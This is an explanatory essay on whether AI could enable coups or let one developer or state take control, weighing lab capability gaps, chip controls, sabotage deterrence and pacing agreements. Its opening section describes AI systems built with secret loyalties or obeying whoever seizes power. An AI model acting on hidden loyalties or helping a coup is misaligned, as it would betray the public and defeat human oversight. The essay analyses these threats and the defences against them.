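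In a 2025 report, Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought described three ways AI could make coups easier. First, AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, and might obey whoever was in charge. Leaders have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet commanders held back from storming the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup failed. Second, a developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems before a government or army adopted them. Third, a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

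The suggested defences are to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, have outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and prevent any small group from having exclusive access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, within and across countries. Slow adoption helps here, because inspectors have more time if an army takes years to replace its soldiers. But a government that fears falling behind its rivals will be tempted to skip the inspections.

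A small group that captures an already strong state avoids many of the difficulties of open conquest. Other countries may arm when a neighbour grows stronger, but they have less time to respond to a capture. The group gets a working army, tax system and police force without having to build them. It also inherits the state's foreign rivals, so capturing the strongest country brings control of the world only if that country could already have defeated the others.

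The new rulers may also damage what they have captured. Stalin removed tens of thousands of army officers in 1937 and 1938, partly to protect himself from a coup. In the winter of 1939 his army performed terribly against Finland, a country with about four million people.

### What it takes to rule

In June 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory over the Soviet Union. Such a victory would leave a vast area, from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without a government or communications and full of starving people.

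James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, suggested in 1995 that difficult occupations need around 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. The Soviet Union had about 170 million people after the Second World War, so occupying it would have taken about 3.4 million troops or police, twice as many people as the United States had in its armed forces in mid-1947. At the same rate, ruling today's world population of more than eight billion by force would take over 160 million people.

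Ruling takes far fewer people when the population consents. At the end of 1945, the United States had about 350,000 troops in Japan, or five for every 1,000 people, and they met almost no resistance. Emperor Hirohito had told his subjects to accept defeat, and Japanese officials stayed in their jobs and carried out American orders. When some of the Allies wanted to try Hirohito as a war criminal, General Douglas MacArthur warned that if they did, he might need at least a million soldiers for an indefinite number of years. Britain governed around 300 million people in India with about 1,000 senior civil servants, because hundreds of thousands of Indian soldiers, clerks and policemen worked for it.

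A ruler that depends on local officials has to keep them willing to cooperate, which limits the orders it can give. Ming China got tribute from Vietnam cheaply because it left Vietnam to govern itself. A conqueror will therefore find it hard to both rule cheaply and impose all its decisions.

Occupation can still be profitable if the conqueror is ruthless enough. By one estimate, French payments to Nazi Germany reached about half of France's output in 1943. French officials and police did much of the work of running the occupation, and Germany had taken over a largely intact economy. An atomic attack of the kind American planners had in mind would have left much less to take.

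AI could let a ruler govern cheaply with less consent from the governed. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. Software could read everyone's messages at a fraction of the cost, and robots might eventually replace the soldiers and factory workers whose cooperation earlier rulers had to win. The ruler would still depend on the people who maintained these machines, but there might be only thousands of them instead of millions.

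## How far ahead are today's AI leaders, and what can their rivals do?

A developer whose AI could replace soldiers and officials would still have to stay ahead of other developers long enough to use it. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. Their models are so close that which one ranks first depends on the test.

### The leading companies

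Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the top scores as of 23 October 2026:

| Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
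| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

Google's best model was three points behind the leaders. In another comparison from earlier in 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points and an average delay of four months, so a three-point gap corresponds to about six weeks. That estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI's score for a single model can change by as much as three points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier given GPT-6 Astra a score of 166.

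Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with a Google model about two points behind Astra. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. Lee had found the same weakness in the previous version of Astra, which set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software.

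Leads at the top have been short. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, also OpenAI's, lasted a little over three months.

Other American developers have sometimes come close. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, matched OpenAI's best model on the ECI in July 2025. In April 2026 Meta released a model that scored about the same as one Anthropic had released two months earlier.

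### China and open-weight models

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. Through about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. They were further behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for a struggle over power. In October Mantell and Stewart estimated that the best open-weight model there, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

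Some reports describe a much smaller gap. In July 2026, after new releases from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American competitors on the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but it beat Claude Fable 5, released about five weeks before Kimi K3, on only 12.

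Other sources express the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent. Such percentages depend on where the scale starts. An eight-point gap on the ECI is about 5 percent of the leaders' score of 169. If Epoch AI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the same gap would be less than 1 percent, but the follower would need just as long to catch up.

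The gap between American and Chinese models may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Most estimates in months lie between four and nine, and they are more useful than the percentages for judging how long an American lead would last if progress in the United States stopped.

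### What the public rankings leave out

Developers usually have stronger models than the ones they sell. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, but Anthropic did not release it until November. METR (2026) judged that version a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic therefore already had a stronger model than Fable 5.1 when Epoch AI published its October scores, which did not include it.

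Other companies hold models back too, and if they all did so for equally long, the public gaps would be accurate. Otherwise we can correct them:

real gap = public gap + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

Suppose a rival's public models are one month behind the leader's. If the leader keeps each model internal for three months before release and the rival does so for one, the rival's internal models are three months behind. A company that needs customers or publicity has a reason to release quickly, so the public gap may understate how far behind it is.

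Developers also have far more computing power than their customers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that companies use their own AI with 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. A company and its customers may therefore get very different results from the same model.

### What is a six-month lead worth?

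METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

If a leader is six months ahead and everyone improves at this rate, its advantage in task length is:

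2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

When the leader's model can handle 27-hour tasks, the rival's can handle tasks of about eight and a half hours. As both improve, the ratio stays at 3.2, but the difference in hours grows.

The figure of 3.2 is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, which would put the factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons are much less certain. They could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours might be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

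But a factor of 3.2 in task length doesn't make the leader 3.2 times as powerful. A rival can split a 27-hour task into shorter ones, and if it has more chips, it can run more copies of its model at once. The same multiplier can also be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

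A small experiment gives some idea of how much a few months' lead helps in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Some worked with Claude Fable 5 and others with Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. Those with the newer model matched the others' eight-hour results in 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. On METR's trend, task length grows by a factor of 2.2 in four months. This was a pilot on a single task, but it suggests that an advantage in task length may translate into a smaller advantage in finished work.

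The tests also favour work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave leading models real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of employees. Seizing control would take a great deal of judgement, for instance about whom to threaten and whom to trust, and we have no good measure of how far ahead anyone is in such judgement.

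### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A lead of a few months would matter much more if the leader's AI kept speeding up its research. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data and staff to study this. As Mowshowitz reports, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and it found no obstacle that would clearly stop progress from getting faster still.

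The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic was hoarding ideas, as the leader does in Kokotajlo's model.

Public evidence for a speed-up is weaker. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI on problems with checkable answers.

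In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues against an imminent explosion. He compared forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes in their own research. At a success rate of 80 percent, the forecast tasks were 33 times as long as the tasks AI actually completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This is a serious objection to forecasts that use test results to measure real work. It is a weaker objection to METR's study of Anthropic, because AI can speed up research by doing only short tasks if it does a great many of them.

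Google has given mixed signals about how much AI is speeding up its progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed between the two statements, or AI may have been helping all along without making overall progress measurably faster.

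In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson responds to METR's findings by saying he now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he did before. He is only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage of it might slow them later, though it hasn't so far.

For rivals, it matters whether they speed up too. Suppose a leader is three months ahead at the old pace of research.

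| After one year | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|
| Both work at twice the old pace | 3 | 6 weeks |
| Only the leader works at twice the old pace | 15 | 15 months |

The leading companies have similar models, so the first row seems closer to the present. Google came within three points of the top of the ECI in the same month it reported no speed-up from AI. It credited its latest gains to more computing power and investment in its organisation. So far, a rival with enough money and chips has been able to keep up with companies whose research may be accelerating. The situation in the second row becomes more likely if a leader stops selling its best models and uses them only for its own research.

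### Copying the leader

A rival can narrow the gap by training its own model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why the accounts could pass for ordinary customers.

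Staying close behind the AI leaders seems to cost far less than leading. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, yet Chinese developers stayed within months of the leaders. These figures leave out government spending. Chinese developers have also made discoveries of their own, so not all of their success comes from copying.

Copying is less useful for overtaking the leader than for catching up. A developer can't query a model that its rival keeps secret, so it can't start copying until the public release. The leader can also block suspicious accounts or hide how its model reasons. If it stops selling the model altogether, it loses the income that pays for its research, as Christiano warned.

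### Pooling resources

Chinese developers already share a good deal by publishing their models. Moonshot based an earlier model, Kimi K2, largely on a design that DeepSeek had published. China Daily reports that a wider group of Chinese developers increasingly matches DeepSeek's advances. Sharing only partly helps them against the American leaders, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can read the same publications and keep their own discoveries to themselves.

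Sharing chips would be a bigger step. All other owners together have about three times as much AI computing power as Google, the largest owner. But they include Google's American competitors and China's developers, who have little reason to trust one another. Competition law would also hinder a merger between the largest American developers.

The strongest companies often help each other. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so Google profits when its competitor does well. Arrangements like this keep several companies near the front, but make it harder for weaker developers to catch up.

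### Denying chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got round this by renting chips in other countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

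Restricting rivals' access to chips is a way for the leading country to preserve its lead. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. The longer interval would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, assuming that each new model is as close to the leaders at release as before. A lag of four to seven months would become seven to ten, which is roughly what Ahmed expects for Chinese models in general.

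The restrictions work less well if companies smuggle chips or China learns to make enough good ones. The restrictions also gave Huawei a protected market at home, which helps it develop alternatives to Nvidia's chips. They probably widen the gap in the short run, but nobody knows whether they will still do so in ten years.

A follower can sometimes restrict the leader's supplies too. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for chipmaking equipment and many weapons. It suspended the controls within weeks as part of a trade truce. This partly answers a problem with Sytsma's simulations, in which a follower restricts the leader's hardware. China can make American-designed chips slower and more expensive to produce, though it can't stop the United States from designing them.

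### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with spying and secret cyberattacks on the computers that train the AI. If that failed, they could attack power stations or bomb data centres. A state that expects such attacks has less reason to try for dominance.

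Sabotage would narrow the lead by slowing the leader. If the leader is six months ahead and each successful attack sets it back three months, two attacks would bring the rival level. The size of the setback depends on the target. A company can restore a deleted model from a copy within days, but it may need a year or more to replace a destroyed data centre and its chips.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticises the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. The two do differ greatly. A state with nuclear weapons can retaliate after an attack, and everyone can see when an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a rival has to act before the leader's project succeeds, and it may not know how close the project is. For example, outsiders learned of METR's September tests of Mythos 5.2 only in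 November, and even METR's reports leave out the most sensitive evidence.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals would need to act well before anyone was close to superintelligence, because the last stages might go too quickly for them to respond. But the earlier they act, the harder it is to tell a bid for domination from ordinary business. Every large developer is building data centres and using AI in its research, so a strict rule would mean attacking all of them, while a loose rule might trigger an attack too late.

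The threat could still have some effect, because a leader can't be sure that its rivals will hold back. The leader may slow down or let in inspectors to reassure them, but it could instead hide its work or attack first.

### Agreeing on limits

The leader and its rivals could also agree to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out one plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants laws that require outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company that has built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

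If every developer had to wait equally long, their order would stay the same. A rival would catch up somewhat during the leader's wait, then fall back during its own. If only American companies had to wait, Chinese developers would gain ground. Three 90-day waits or four 60-day waits would use up a seven-month lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

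Critics suspect that such rules would protect the companies that propose them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). A large company can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than a new competitor can. Still, the leaders would also be making a sacrifice, because they would have to wait just when a stronger model would help them most.

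An agreement between the United States and China would matter more for the balance between states. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) notes that China's account of their meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, so for now it doesn't change the American lead.

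Each side would also want to check that the other was keeping its promises. Inspectors can count chips in a known data centre, but would find it harder to discover a secret one or to see what researchers had learned from a model. A country with a small lead might give it up if it trusted the inspections, but one that expected to win soon would have less reason to sign an agreement.

### Could one of them take control?

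People who think a single developer or state could take control mostly expect today's small gaps to grow. In their view, a company that is three months ahead when AI takes over its research could make years of progress before the next company reaches the same point. It might then have weapons, or methods of hacking and persuasion, that nobody else could counter. METR's findings make this more plausible than it seemed a year ago, and Mowshowitz thinks simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

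Those who doubt that a single leader could take control point out that the leader keeps changing and that followers have stayed within months of the front, even with far less money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top models as shrinking and says that companies increasingly compete on cost and reliability instead. A government can also block a company's chip purchases, take over its data centres or arrest its managers, and a company that took control of its own government would still face other states.

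A state has a better chance of taking control than a company, because it could combine the work of several developers and would not need to fear its own police. If the American government merged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, the lead over China would no longer depend on which company was ahead that month. China would see the merger happen and, if today's estimates are right, would have about four to nine months to catch up.

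Several of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether the best secret models are far ahead of the public ones. Researchers can test whether AI speeds up a whole company's progress or only its programming, and whether a shortage of chips cancels the gain. They can also measure how long followers take to reproduce each advance, as Epoch AI already does for public models.

Other disagreements are about what people will choose to do, such as whether a president would take over an AI company, whether China would risk war by bombing a data centre, or whether engineers would refuse to help with a coup. Even perfect tests of AI models would not settle these disagreements.

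Much of the evidence on the factual questions already exists, but it belongs to companies that have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's report.
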